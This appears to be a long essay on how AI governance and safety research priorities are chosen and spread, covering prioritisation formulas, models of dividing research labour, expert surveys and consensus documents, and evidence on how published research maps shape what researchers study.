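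If Dafoe's estimate is right, rankings of questions matter much less than they appear to. In the earlier example of two invented questions, one extra researcher produces answers worth 4 units on verification and 18 on tax, an average of 11. If answers make up 20 percent of the total value on average, the other benefits average 44 units. If those benefits are the same for both questions, the totals are 48 for verification and 62 for tax, and tax's advantage shrinks from 350 percent to 29 percent.

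The other benefits needn't be the same, and a small difference between them could reverse the order. Verification would rank higher if it produced about a third more of them than tax did. That could happen if the project brought cryptographers into a field that had none, or put a researcher in regular contact with inspectors who would later negotiate an agreement. A ranking by the value of the answers leaves out these benefits. A funder who accepts the field-building model would want to know who will do the work and where they are likely to go next, which a list of questions doesn't include.

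The 80 percent figure is one person's guess, and Dafoe was running a research centre that existed partly to build the field. He also expected the product model to become more suitable as particular problems became clearer and needed written solutions. That has probably happened in some areas. A government drafting rules on reporting training runs needs correct definitions this month, and a well-trained researcher with the wrong definition is little help. Even in 2020, Dafoe thought most people should probably concentrate on producing good research, because that is how they would gain expertise and a reputation. Working on a badly chosen question can still be good training, but it is harder to build a reputation that way if nobody wanted the answer.

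### When everyone reads the same table

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommended the three factors to individual researchers who want to reduce existential risk from AI. They warned in an appendix that the framework should not guide whole research communities, influential intellectuals or grantmakers, because it estimates the value of a small addition to existing work. If an entire community abandoned every problem that wasn't neglected, those problems would become far more neglected and the original estimates would be wrong.

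Their own ratings show how this could happen. They gave twelve technical problems one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and said that the choice of a problem should depend on the product of the three. Honest AI, which is about getting models to assert only what they hold to be true, gets three, three and two. Its product is 18, which ties with three other problems for first place. Transparency, the study of how models work inside, gets three, one and one. Its product is 3, the lowest of the twelve, despite the top rating for importance. If every reader moved to the four leading problems, nobody would be studying transparency, and its neglectedness rating would then be far too low. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the ratings a rough sketch and expected them to change.

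They also thought people put too much weight on neglectedness because it is often the easiest factor to estimate. Researchers would dismiss a problem simply because somebody else was interested in it. Even a crowded problem can be the best choice if it is important and tractable enough.

The objection is fair, but it concerns how people use the formula more than the formula itself. In the invented example, a nineteenth newcomer who knew about the other eighteen would choose verification by this method. The problem arises when all nineteen read the same table on the same day and none knows what the others have decided. A published research map creates this situation more often than a private conversation with an adviser does.

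### Ten researchers and two questions

The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied a similar problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined scientists choosing between two methods of working out the structure of a molecule. Each method's chance of success depended on how many people used it. If every scientist chose the method that looked more promising, the community could do worse than if some tried the other. A group can therefore divide its work poorly even when each member's beliefs and choices are reasonable on their own.

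The same reasoning applies to questions on a research map. Suppose ten researchers face two questions, and an answer to the first is worth 10 and an answer to the second 6. Each researcher who works on a question has an independent 20 percent chance of answering it. If *n* researchers work on the same question, the chance that they all fail is 0.8^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^n.

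If all ten choose the more valuable question, their chance of success is 89 percent and the expected value is 8.93. The best split is six people on the first question and four on the second, which has an expected value of 10 × (1 − 0.8^6) + 6 × (1 − 0.8^4), or 10.92. The last four people would add little to the first question, since somebody will probably answer it without them, but they give the second a 59 percent chance of being answered.

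The split is even more useful if the map is wrong. Suppose the mapmaker swapped the two values, so the question everyone believes is worth 10 is really worth 6.

| Expected value | Map is right | Map has the values reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten on the question ranked first | 8.93 | 5.36 |
| Six on the question ranked first, four on the other | 10.92 | 10.33 |

With perfect knowledge, the researchers could get 10.92 in either case. They lose about half of that if they all work on the wrong question, but about 5 percent if they split six to four the wrong way round. A field that divides its labour therefore depends much less on the quality of its map.

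The group can reach this result without anyone assigning people to questions. Suppose the ten researchers choose one after another, and each picks the question where an extra person adds the most expected value. The first three choose the first question. The fourth would add 1.02 there and 1.20 on the second question, so he or she chooses the second. After all ten have chosen, six are on the first question and four on the second. The same advice that worked badly when everyone followed it at once produces the best possible division when people take turns and can see each other's choices.

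Kitcher also argued that a desire for credit, though less noble than love of truth, can help spread researchers across questions. Suppose everyone working on a question is equally likely to get the credit for answering it. If all ten researchers work on the first question, each can expect 0.89 units of credit, while one who moves alone to the second can expect 1.20. People keep moving until eight are on the first question and two are on the second, when nobody gains by switching. The expected value of the research is then 10.48, which is less than with the best split but much more than if everyone had stayed on the first question. Credit may spread people out less reliably in AI governance, since a researcher who leaves a fashionable topic may also lose a grant.

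### When splitting up is a mistake

Dividing the researchers helps in this example because of several assumptions. The researchers are equally able, the two questions are equally hard, and one person's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The values of the two answers add together, and a second answer to the same question is worth nothing.

The assumption about difficulty matters most. If each person has only a 1 percent chance of success, ten people working on the same question are unlikely to duplicate each other's success.
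Putting all ten on the first question then produces an expected value of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the six–four split. So a hard question can justify assigning many people to it, as long as the field is reasonably confident that it has picked the right one.

Moving one person to the second question also doesn't help if the gap in value is too large. With the original 20 percent chance, the tenth person on the first question adds about 0.27. A lone researcher on the second question adds more than that only if its answer is worth at least 1.35. If it is worth less, all ten should stay on the first question.

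Some work requires a minimum team. If a convincing test of chip verification needed eight people, a group of six would achieve nothing, and splitting into smaller groups would waste most of the field's effort. Questions can also depend on each other. A design for an inspection agency may be useless until somebody knows whether inspectors can verify anything. If so, the values of the two questions shouldn't be added as if they were independent.

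The case for variety is stronger when researchers are similar. Ten people with the same training may all fail for the same reason, so the real chance of success on a crowded question could be well below 89 percent. Some of them could move to another question, or they could all stay on the same one and use different methods, which is closer to Kitcher's original case.

### Searching without knowing the values

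The scientists in Kitcher's model know how promising each option is, but researchers in a new field often have to find out as they go. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated this search in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). They represented a research topic as a hilly landscape in which each spot was a possible approach and its height was the significance of what a scientist would learn there. Their simulated scientists could see only the ground nearby.

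Some of the scientists were "followers", who were drawn to approaches that others had already tried, while others were "mavericks", who avoided them. Groups of only followers did worse than scientists who ignored each other, and groups of only mavericks did much better than either. Followers also discovered more when mavericks were added to their group. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two would be ideal in many areas of research, partly because being a maverick is likely to take more resources.

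J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015) disputed this in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. They identified errors behind the earlier conclusions and argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. They also found reasons to doubt the benefits of learning from others on more complicated landscapes, where a good approach might be right next to a bad one. If a field's questions are like this, its researchers can't assume that copying a successful neighbour will help.

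In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015), Johanna Thoma objected to different parts of the model. She thought its scientists had implausibly limited choices, so she built a version in which they could move further. In that version, a mix of people who explore new approaches and people who develop existing ones did better than explorers alone, provided the scientists weren't too inflexible about changing topic. That condition is hard to meet in AI governance, where a lawyer who has spent five years on liability can't easily start testing chips, however good the new question looks.

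These disputes don't affect the simple arithmetic, but they undermine any general rule about how many mavericks a field should have. The right number depends on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows for AI governance.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) examines how long a field should stay divided. Its simulated scientists choose between two methods, see how well they work, and share results with some of their colleagues. If everyone hears everything immediately, a few unlucky results can persuade the whole group to abandon the better method. Nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman's real-world example is stomach ulcers. After an influential 1954 study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, most researchers stopped pursuing the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s, when it turned out to be correct.

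Scientists in Zollman's model kept using different methods for longer when they communicated with fewer people or began with strong opinions. Either condition could help the group reach the right answer. With both, some scientists could continue with the worse method after the evidence was clear, so Zollman favoured temporary disagreement.

A widely read research map could have the same drawback as Zollman's best-connected network, because one early judgment reaches everyone at once. The comparison has limits, since researchers can see whether a medical treatment works, but a wrong judgment about how important a governance question is might never produce a clear result. That makes it harder to know when a disagreement has lasted long enough.

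### Three ways of pooling judgment

One way to improve a map is to ask more people, and three recent attempts did this in different ways. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked people in the field in late 2022 which goals they wanted funders to support. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked technical researchers to score areas of their own expertise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference where researchers, AI companies, governments and civil society groups looked for common ground.

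| | Rethink Priorities | O'Brien and colleagues | *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose views counted** | 229 invited, 107 replied | 515 invited, 53 replied | More than 100 participants from 11 countries |
| **What they considered** | 53 intermediate goals for AI governance | 105 areas of technical research | A draft based on earlier reports and agendas |
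| **How they combined views** | Questions about funding for each goal | Average importance × average tractability | Rounds of written and in-person feedback |
| **Result** | A summary available on request | A ranking | A list without a ranking |

### The 2022 survey of governance goals

Rethink Priorities defined an intermediate goal as one that is more specific than "reduce existential accident risk from AI" but less specific than a particular project. In global health, an example would be developing better malaria vaccines. In its survey, Rethink Priorities also asked each person for their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with good long-term results. It also asked how likely a catastrophe was and when transformative AI would arrive.

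This was the only one of the three exercises that was mainly about governance, and its reply rate of 47 percent is good. The 107 replies outnumber the 60 or so people Clarke had estimated were in longtermist AI governance that January, so either that estimate was low or many respondents worked at the edges of the field. But the invitations went to people Rethink Priorities thought were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, so the answers can't show what labour economists or civil rights lawyers would have chosen. Open Philanthropy commissioned the project and was also one of the main funders of the people likely to receive the survey, so some respondents were presumably commenting on goals they hoped to pursue with its money.

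Rethink Priorities shares the summary of results only with people who request it and agree to a policy on passing it on, so outsiders can't openly debate which goals ranked first. The survey also ended at an unlucky time, in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone who had worked on it later wrote for Rethink Priorities that events since then had opened new policy opportunities, and that readers might notice "odd omissions". Two training programmes had nevertheless put the report on their reading lists. The report is now more useful as a source of ideas, and as a record of what one community thought just before governments became interested, than as a guide to what to fund.

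### The 2025 survey of technical research

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and policy to compare technical work in detail. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

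The survey had no separate question about neglectedness, but the tractability question partly measures it. In the ratio formula, tractability multiplied by neglectedness is the share of a problem solved per extra dollar. The tractability question asked what $10 million would achieve, which is roughly that product. The answer depends on how much money an area already has, so a respondent who doesn't know will get it wrong. The scores also measure strength of agreement, not amounts of good, so an area with a score of 20 isn't necessarily twice as promising as one with 10.

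Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons scored 20.22, and testing for deception and related behaviour scored 20.19. Monitoring AI agents ranked fourth, with 19.70. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests of dangerous abilities, and traditional machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom.

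The exact order means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all of them gave it 5. If one had chosen 4, its score would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have come third. The search for hidden abilities in models came sixth with 18.59, but 16 people rated it, so its result is a better basis for a decision. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because too few people had rated them, and asked readers to treat the results as "directional".

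For their survey, O'Brien and colleagues first invited lead authors from papers they had chosen as examples of each area. An area without published papers had no lead authors to invite, so the survey, like a literature review, tends to overlook it. Of the 43 respondents who gave their background, 84 percent specialised in machine learning or computer science and 7 percent in public policy or governance. Only one worked mainly for a government. Respondents picked the areas they knew, so their answers were better informed, but they could also favour their own subjects. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could check how much this happened.

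The choice of $10 million and two years also affected the ranking. Respondents gave "access control and interface hardening", which covers ways to prevent unauthorized access to AI systems, an average of 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 13, far below the leaders. A government willing to spend $500 million over ten years might reasonably put it near the top. O'Brien and colleagues listed such areas separately for this reason.

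*Introducing AI Security Priorities* (Irregular, 2026) describes an agenda by the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others, which drew on more than 20 experts. The agenda lists the ten most important priorities separately from the ten most cost-effective. The cost-effective list is mostly foundational work, such as shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices. The importance list has more work that needs governments, large partnerships or deep technical research, and many of its items are among the hardest to carry out. A small charity and a defence ministry can each use the list that suits their budget, which a single combined score wouldn't allow.

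### Consensus without a ranking

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* began with proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and about a dozen other documents, including the map by Reuel and colleagues and some documents from AI companies. Participants discussed a draft in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the organisers revised it several times after further comments. The result groups technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment, but doesn't rank these areas by importance.

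*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reflects a wider range of institutions than either survey. Its contributors include people from an Indian government ministry, the European AI Office, Shanghai AI Lab and the Korean, Japanese and British AI safety or security institutes. Because they come from 11 countries, the list is useful to a diplomat who needs a topic on which rival governments might cooperate.

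Seeking agreement gives unusual ideas less chance of getting in. A question that ten participants consider crucial and ninety consider pointless would probably disappear or survive only in vaguer wording. But if the ten are right, it could be the most valuable question for a few people to work on. A survey can at least record the disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues found that several areas of hardware and infrastructure security were among those that divided respondents most, which could interest a funder looking for people to fill the smaller side of a six–four split.

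These exercises are less independent than they look. The map by Reuel and colleagues influenced both the Singapore document and the list of areas that O'Brien and colleagues asked about. Both also drew on a survey of technical problems by Anwar and others. Some of the same people also appear repeatedly. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore document include Hendrycks, Stephen Clare of the *International AI Safety Report* and Miro Plueckebaum, a co-author of the risk management map. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but when two lists feature a question prominently, both may have started from the same earlier list, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate judgments would be.

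## How a published map changes what researchers work on

A list of questions can influence which topics researchers choose even if they never read it, because its questions turn up again in later lists, courses and grant programmes. It can also influence their choice through shared vocabulary, lists of suggested projects, hiring and citation.

### Routes from the document to the researcher

A map can give a kind of work a name, which makes the work easier to search for, advertise and defend to a supervisor. Reuel and colleagues cite plenty of work on technical AI governance that their first search missed because the papers didn't use that name. A name's meaning can also change as it spreads. "Structural risk" first meant a way of looking at risk, but writers later used it for a category of risks.

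Courses teach beginners what the basic problems are supposed to be. The AI Safety Fundamentals course grew out of a reading group in Cambridge that newcomers kept leaving because they couldn't follow the discussion. Effective Thesis' *Governance of artificial intelligence*, a guide for students looking for a thesis topic, recommends starting with an online curriculum.

Effective Thesis, which last updated the same guide in October 2022, filled it with questions copied from Dafoe's agenda, GovAI's *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* and several other agendas, and grouped them by discipline. Without opening Dafoe's agenda, a history student could find his question about whether great powers would give enough power to a global inspection agency, along with the failed nuclear proposals of 1946 as a case to study. The ideas from GovAI included Garfinkel's suggestion to collect popular memes about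 AI, such as "Data is the new oil", and work out which ones mislead people.

Fellowships often work similarly, with mentors proposing projects to junior researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Whoever writes the project descriptions for such a programme has a lot of influence over participants' first topics.

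Funders publish calls for proposals, which are research maps that offer funding. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has one for AI governance. An applicant whose idea fits a heading in the call doesn't first have to explain why the subject deserves attention.

Grants also create jobs. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found CSET, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field. Someone who would never apply for a grant to study semiconductor supply chains might well take a job studying them.

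Finally, a published list is convenient to cite. Researchers usually have to justify their topic in the first paragraph of a paper, and "experts consider this a priority" is more persuasive with a reference. Mapmakers also cite other maps, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the grid by Reuel and colleagues.

### How funding, forums and courses built a community

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study several of these routes together. They describe people in AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how this community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

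They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that surpass human intelligence) and follows debates on web forums. The student takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety papers in the evenings. It becomes clear only later how much one community influenced all of these decisions.

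Shazeda Ahmed gave more detail in an Overthink interview, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Her team started in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Many people in the community had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and they had often read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. Ahmed thought the community wasn't very big at the time but very well funded.

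The study is good evidence that people met the same ideas through several channels at once, but it doesn't measure how many changed topic as a result. Ahmed is also openly critical of the community and described institutions as falling for "hype". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) mentions a risk of "monoculture" in its summary of the study, which is a reasonable worry about any group that learns from one canon. But members of the Cambridge reading group had too little shared background to hold a useful discussion.

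80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025, and attributes much of the growth to deliberate recruiting and training. 80,000 Hours does some of that recruiting, so it has an interest in this explanation. By its estimate, most people now in the field must have chosen their first topic in it since 2017.

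Funding and research have tracked each other only loosely. In the figures collected for *A genealogy of AI safety*, annual grants for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of the growth in publications. Interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, grew from 69 papers in 2021 to 657 in 2025 with only about $1 million in grants specifically for it. These figures come from keyword searches and leave out salaries at AI companies, which employ many interpretability researchers. Even so, a funder's call seems to be only one of several reasons a subject grows.

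The collapse of FTX in November 2022 cut off a major source of AI safety funding. Its Future Fund had given $18.7 million to named AI safety projects in about half a year. AI safety papers still increased from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, so the effect of losing the funding is hard to separate from the effect of the surge in public interest.

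### What a review does to the papers it cites

The best measurements of how documents redirect attention come from outside AI. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, studied about 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. They counted an article as a review if it appeared in an Annual Reviews journal, where editors invite experts to summarise a field. Many reviews in other journals were therefore left in the comparison group, which probably makes the effects look smaller than they are.

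The researchers modelled how each article's citations would normally rise and fall with age, then looked for a change after a review cited the article. They didn't count citations from the reviews themselves. They also adjusted for how closely an article resembled those that reviews tend to cite.

An article with average characteristics would be expected to receive about 11 percent fewer citations in each year after a review article first cited it. The articles that reviews cite aren't average, and their median loss was larger, at 38 percent according to McMahan's summary of the work. About 30 percent of reviewed articles gained citations, but only about 12 percent of those, or roughly four in every hundred reviewed articles, more than doubled them.

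A likely reason for the losses is that people cite the review instead. For example, someone who mentions checking a developer's training records can save time by citing Reuel and colleagues rather than the researchers who designed the protocol.

McMahan and McFarland also studied how the reviewed papers related to each other. They linked two papers whenever a later article cited both, and compared the links in the seven years before and after each review. Before the review, a typical field had several tight clusters connected by a few papers. Afterwards, it looked more like a wheel with a small number of papers at the hub, and the papers that had connected the clusters were especially likely to be among those at the hub.

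These changes might have happened anyway, because editors commission reviews of fields that are just taking shape. McMahan and McFarland therefore matched each review with an article elsewhere that cited a similar set of papers, which gave them about 6,500 pairs.

| Effect of a review, in standard deviations | Compared with articles in general | Compared with similar articles |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between the papers it cites | −0.145 | −0.109 |
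| Clustering among those papers | −0.208 | −0.070 |

The effects were modest even before the fairer comparison, which removed about two thirds of the effect on clustering. Editors had apparently been choosing fields whose clusters were already breaking up.

If research maps work in the same way, researchers will mostly cite a few papers that connect a map's headings and overlook the rest of the literature. But more people can start working on a question even as the original paper on it loses citations, so the study is better evidence about how attention shifts within a field than about which questions gain researchers.

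### Ten years after the hundred questions

Conservation science has a closer equivalent to a research map. After several rounds of discussion and voting at a 2008 workshop, scientists and practitioners agreed on 100 questions whose answers would do most to protect biodiversity. About a decade later, *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) examined how much research each question had received.

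They asked 222 people to each rate the relevance of ten randomly chosen questions. They measured research effort by counting relevant review papers published since 2009, because they had found that the number of reviews closely tracked the number of ordinary papers.

Climate change received the most attention, with four of the ten most-studied questions, and marine questions were also studied a lot. Three of the five least-studied questions were about the effects of conservation interventions. Respondents considered questions about freshwater ecosystems among the most relevant, yet these received little research. In a separate search covering the previous five years, Jucker and colleagues found 72 percent more publications on marine than on freshwater biodiversity. Marine and freshwater questions each had their own section of the list, so being listed was not enough to attract much research.

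These numbers cannot show which questions gained research because of the list, because Jucker and colleagues had no count from before 2009 and did not look at questions the workshop left out. Climate change would surely have attracted conservation scientists without the list.

They did find direct evidence of the citation route. By July 2016, 229 publications had cited the list, 70 of them to justify research on one of its topics. Some of the researchers may have picked their topic first and found the justification later. The citing publications are also few compared with the wider literature. Jucker and colleagues estimated an average of 53 relevant reviews per question, or about 5,300 in total if a review can count for several questions. Even if every publication that cited the list were one of those reviews, they would make up only about 4 percent of the total.

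Respondents tended to give higher relevance scores to subjects they knew well. Jucker and colleagues couldn't tell whether researchers work on the most pressing problems or consider problems pressing because they have worked on them. If a published map has made some topics familiar, experts surveyed for an update could give those topics higher scores for that reason alone.

### What it costs to change direction

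Researchers can read a list with little effort, but acting on it can be expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for proposals on a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. Which of these competitions scientists enter reveals something about their preferences, so Myers compared their decisions with the money on offer and with how far each subject was from their earlier work.

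In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a summary written before publication, Myers (2019) estimated that a 30 percent change in direction costs roughly $4 million in expected funding, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Similarity to past work mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

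Myers also compared winners and losers with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their work was closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted grants may still be worthwhile, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

Changing direction probably costs less in AI governance than in biomedicine. A biomedical scientist may need new equipment and staff, while a lawyer who moves from liability to inspection agencies mostly needs time to read. Even so, several million dollars moves established researchers only part of the way toward a new topic, so a map that offers only a good argument is unlikely to move many of them.

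Students have no established direction to give up, so Myers's figure hardly applies to them. In such a fast-growing field, a map probably has most of its effect on newcomers, through thesis guides, courses and fellowships. That would also make its effects last longer than a grant's, because someone who has spent three years on a thesis will be reluctant to change direction.

### Why an early map may have an advantage

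Early documents may also keep their influence if the field becomes large. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that the most-cited papers were much harder to displace in subjects that published more papers each year.

| Papers published in a subject in one year | Correlation between the order of its 50 most-cited papers in that year and the next | Share of new papers that disrupted earlier work |
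|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 13% |

A paper counts as disruptive here if later researchers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000.

Chu and Evans think overloaded readers make sense of new papers by relating them to familiar ones, which encourages authors to stay close to familiar ideas. They acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out other causes, but they tested the most obvious one, that large fields are older, and field size still made a difference.

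AI governance is at the small end of this range. Even the broader count of AI safety papers in *A genealogy of AI safety* reached only 3,813 in 2025, so a new map can still replace an old one fairly easily. But that count had more than quadrupled in two years. If the same pattern holds for research maps, anyone who thinks the current ones leave out something important will find them easier to correct now than later.

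### From a question about computing power to a legal threshold

The attempt to govern AI through computing power looks like the field's best example of a question on a research list that led to a law. Dafoe's 2018 agenda mentioned the subject only briefly. A few years later, Markus Anderljung of GovAI called computing power "a very promising node for AI governance" in the list of research ideas. He expected powerful systems to need enormous amounts of computing power and thought it would be easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Effective Thesis repeated the passage for students in 2022.

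By 2024 there was a substantial body of work. Anderljung, Lennart Heim and others published a long overview of the subject that year, and Reuel and colleagues gave computing power a whole column of their grid. Governments were acting as well:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. |
| October 2023 | A US executive order requires developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revokes it in January 2025. |
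| August 2025 | The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. |
| January 2026 | A California law, SB 53, takes effect. It requires transparency from developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. |

In May 2026 the EU provisionally agreed on its first amendments to the AI Act, which leave the obligations for general-purpose models unchanged.

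The sequence fits the idea that maps lead to research and research leads to law, but the details fit less well. Anderljung asked researchers whether governments should set up funds for computing power and, "seeing as they are likely to be set up", how to design them. The laws instead use computing power to decide which developers have extra duties. Anderljung's wording also shows that he expected governments to act whether or not anyone took up the question.

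Officials also didn't need an AI governance researcher to suggest a threshold based on operations, because American export controls had used one for computers in the 1990s. Once the leading companies were visibly getting better results by using more chips, researchers and governments both had good reason to become interested in chips at about the same time.

A link through hiring is more plausible. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, took a White House post on technology and national security in 2021, the year before the chip restrictions, so people who had studied the question were close to the decision. To find out how much their research mattered, a historian would need to see drafts of the rules or ask the officials who chose the numbers.

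### Whether the map or the choice came first

People who write a research map often intend to work on its questions themselves, and their funders may have decided to pay for that work before the map existed. Research would then appear to follow the map even if nobody had read it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), for example, set out five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces several major lines of later work to this agenda. But Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also co-wrote the 2017 paper that helped establish training AI on human preferences, and Chris Olah, another co-author, went on to lead early work on interpretability. They might well have done this work without publishing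 a list. The list may also have led many other people to work on these problems, but we can't infer that just from their work having come later.

Funders make it harder to tell whether a published map changed what researchers work on. If Open Philanthropy later funded a goal that ranked highly in the Rethink Priorities survey, the survey might have influenced that decision, or respondents might have ranked the goal highly because they already expected it to be funded.

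Simple comparisons can also make a document look less effective than it is. Myers describes how funders aim targeted calls at neglected topics. Research on such a topic could double after a call and still be below the average for all topics, so comparing only the totals would wrongly suggest that the call had failed.

A better test would compare the questions on a list with similar questions that nearly made it. The conservation workshop held votes, so its records might show which questions only just got in and which only just missed. Researchers could then count the papers on each question for several years before and after publication, ideally without knowing which questions were on the list. In this example, all the figures are invented:

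| Average papers per question per year | Three years before the list | Year of publication | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that just missed the list | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Listed questions, if the list has an effect | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Listed questions, if the list records an existing trend | 2 | 6 | 15 |

The last two rows look the same from the year of publication onwards, but the earlier figures differ. If the list has an effect, research on the listed questions grows at the same rate as research on the others until publication, and then grows faster. If the list records a trend, research on the listed questions has already tripled before publication, and it grows slightly more slowly afterwards.

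Knowing who wrote the new papers would also help. If most came from the map's authors and people they already worked with, the map probably recorded plans they already had. Papers by strangers who cite the map, or who found the question in a course, would be better evidence of influence. But leaving out everyone with a connection to the authors could exclude people the map did influence, because some may have formed that connection after reading it.

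The comparison also cannot show whether a map attracts new work or only moves existing work from unlisted questions to listed ones. If a researcher who would have written one paper on an unlisted question writes it on a listed question instead, the gap between the two groups grows by two papers, although the total amount of research stays the same. To distinguish the two effects, the study would need a third group of questions, from a neighbouring field whose researchers are unlikely to read the map.

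O'Brien and colleagues left out the areas with too few ratings, which may have accidentally made such a study possible. An area just above the cut-off might have only one more respondent than an area just below it, a difference close to chance. In a few years, somebody could check whether the areas that stayed in the ranking gained more research than those that narrowly missed it.

A mapmaker could also run an experiment by writing more good questions than necessary, publishing a random selection first, and holding the rest back for two years. The main drawback would be the delay to some good questions. With 20 or 30 questions in each group, however, the experiment would detect only a fairly large effect.

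## Measuring which problems receive little research

Anyone who suspects that researchers are overlooking a problem can try to measure how much work it receives. Since 2025, several groups have done this for AI in much the same way. They choose a set of documents and a set of categories, sort the documents into the categories, and count how many fall in each. A category's coverage is the number or share of documents in it.

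Each of these steps can change the result. Suppose a keyword search for work on people losing skills to AI finds ten papers, of which eight are relevant. If the search finds only a quarter of the relevant papers because the rest use other words, the true number is 8 / 0.25, or 32. The error hardly matters in a set of 18,000 papers, where 32 is still very few, but in a set of 100 the search would have missed a major subject that makes up about a third of the papers.

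### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, including research that OpenAI and Anthropic published only on their own websites. They used keywords and AI models to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories.

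The companies' safety papers were mostly about testing and alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend. Most of this work concerns models before release. Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers, including those not about safety, for high-risk topics that arise once people use the products, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These topics made up 6 percent of the universities' generative AI papers and 4 percent of the companies'. Many of the papers counted weren't about safety, and only 26 percent of the medical ones were.

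The search terms were narrow. A paper counted as medical if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, health insurance or clinicians, so the search could easily have missed a paper on whether chatbots give patients good advice. The true shares are probably higher, but a search that found 4 percent would have to have missed most of the relevant papers for the true share to be large.

The gap between companies and universities also varies by topic. After Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for joint papers, the universities had about 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies. They had 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8, but only 28 on accuracy to the companies' 24. Accuracy, which covers coding errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), therefore made up about twice as large a share of the companies' papers as of the universities'.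 This fits Strauss and colleagues' suspicion that commercial incentives influence what companies study, since customers notice a product's mistakes.

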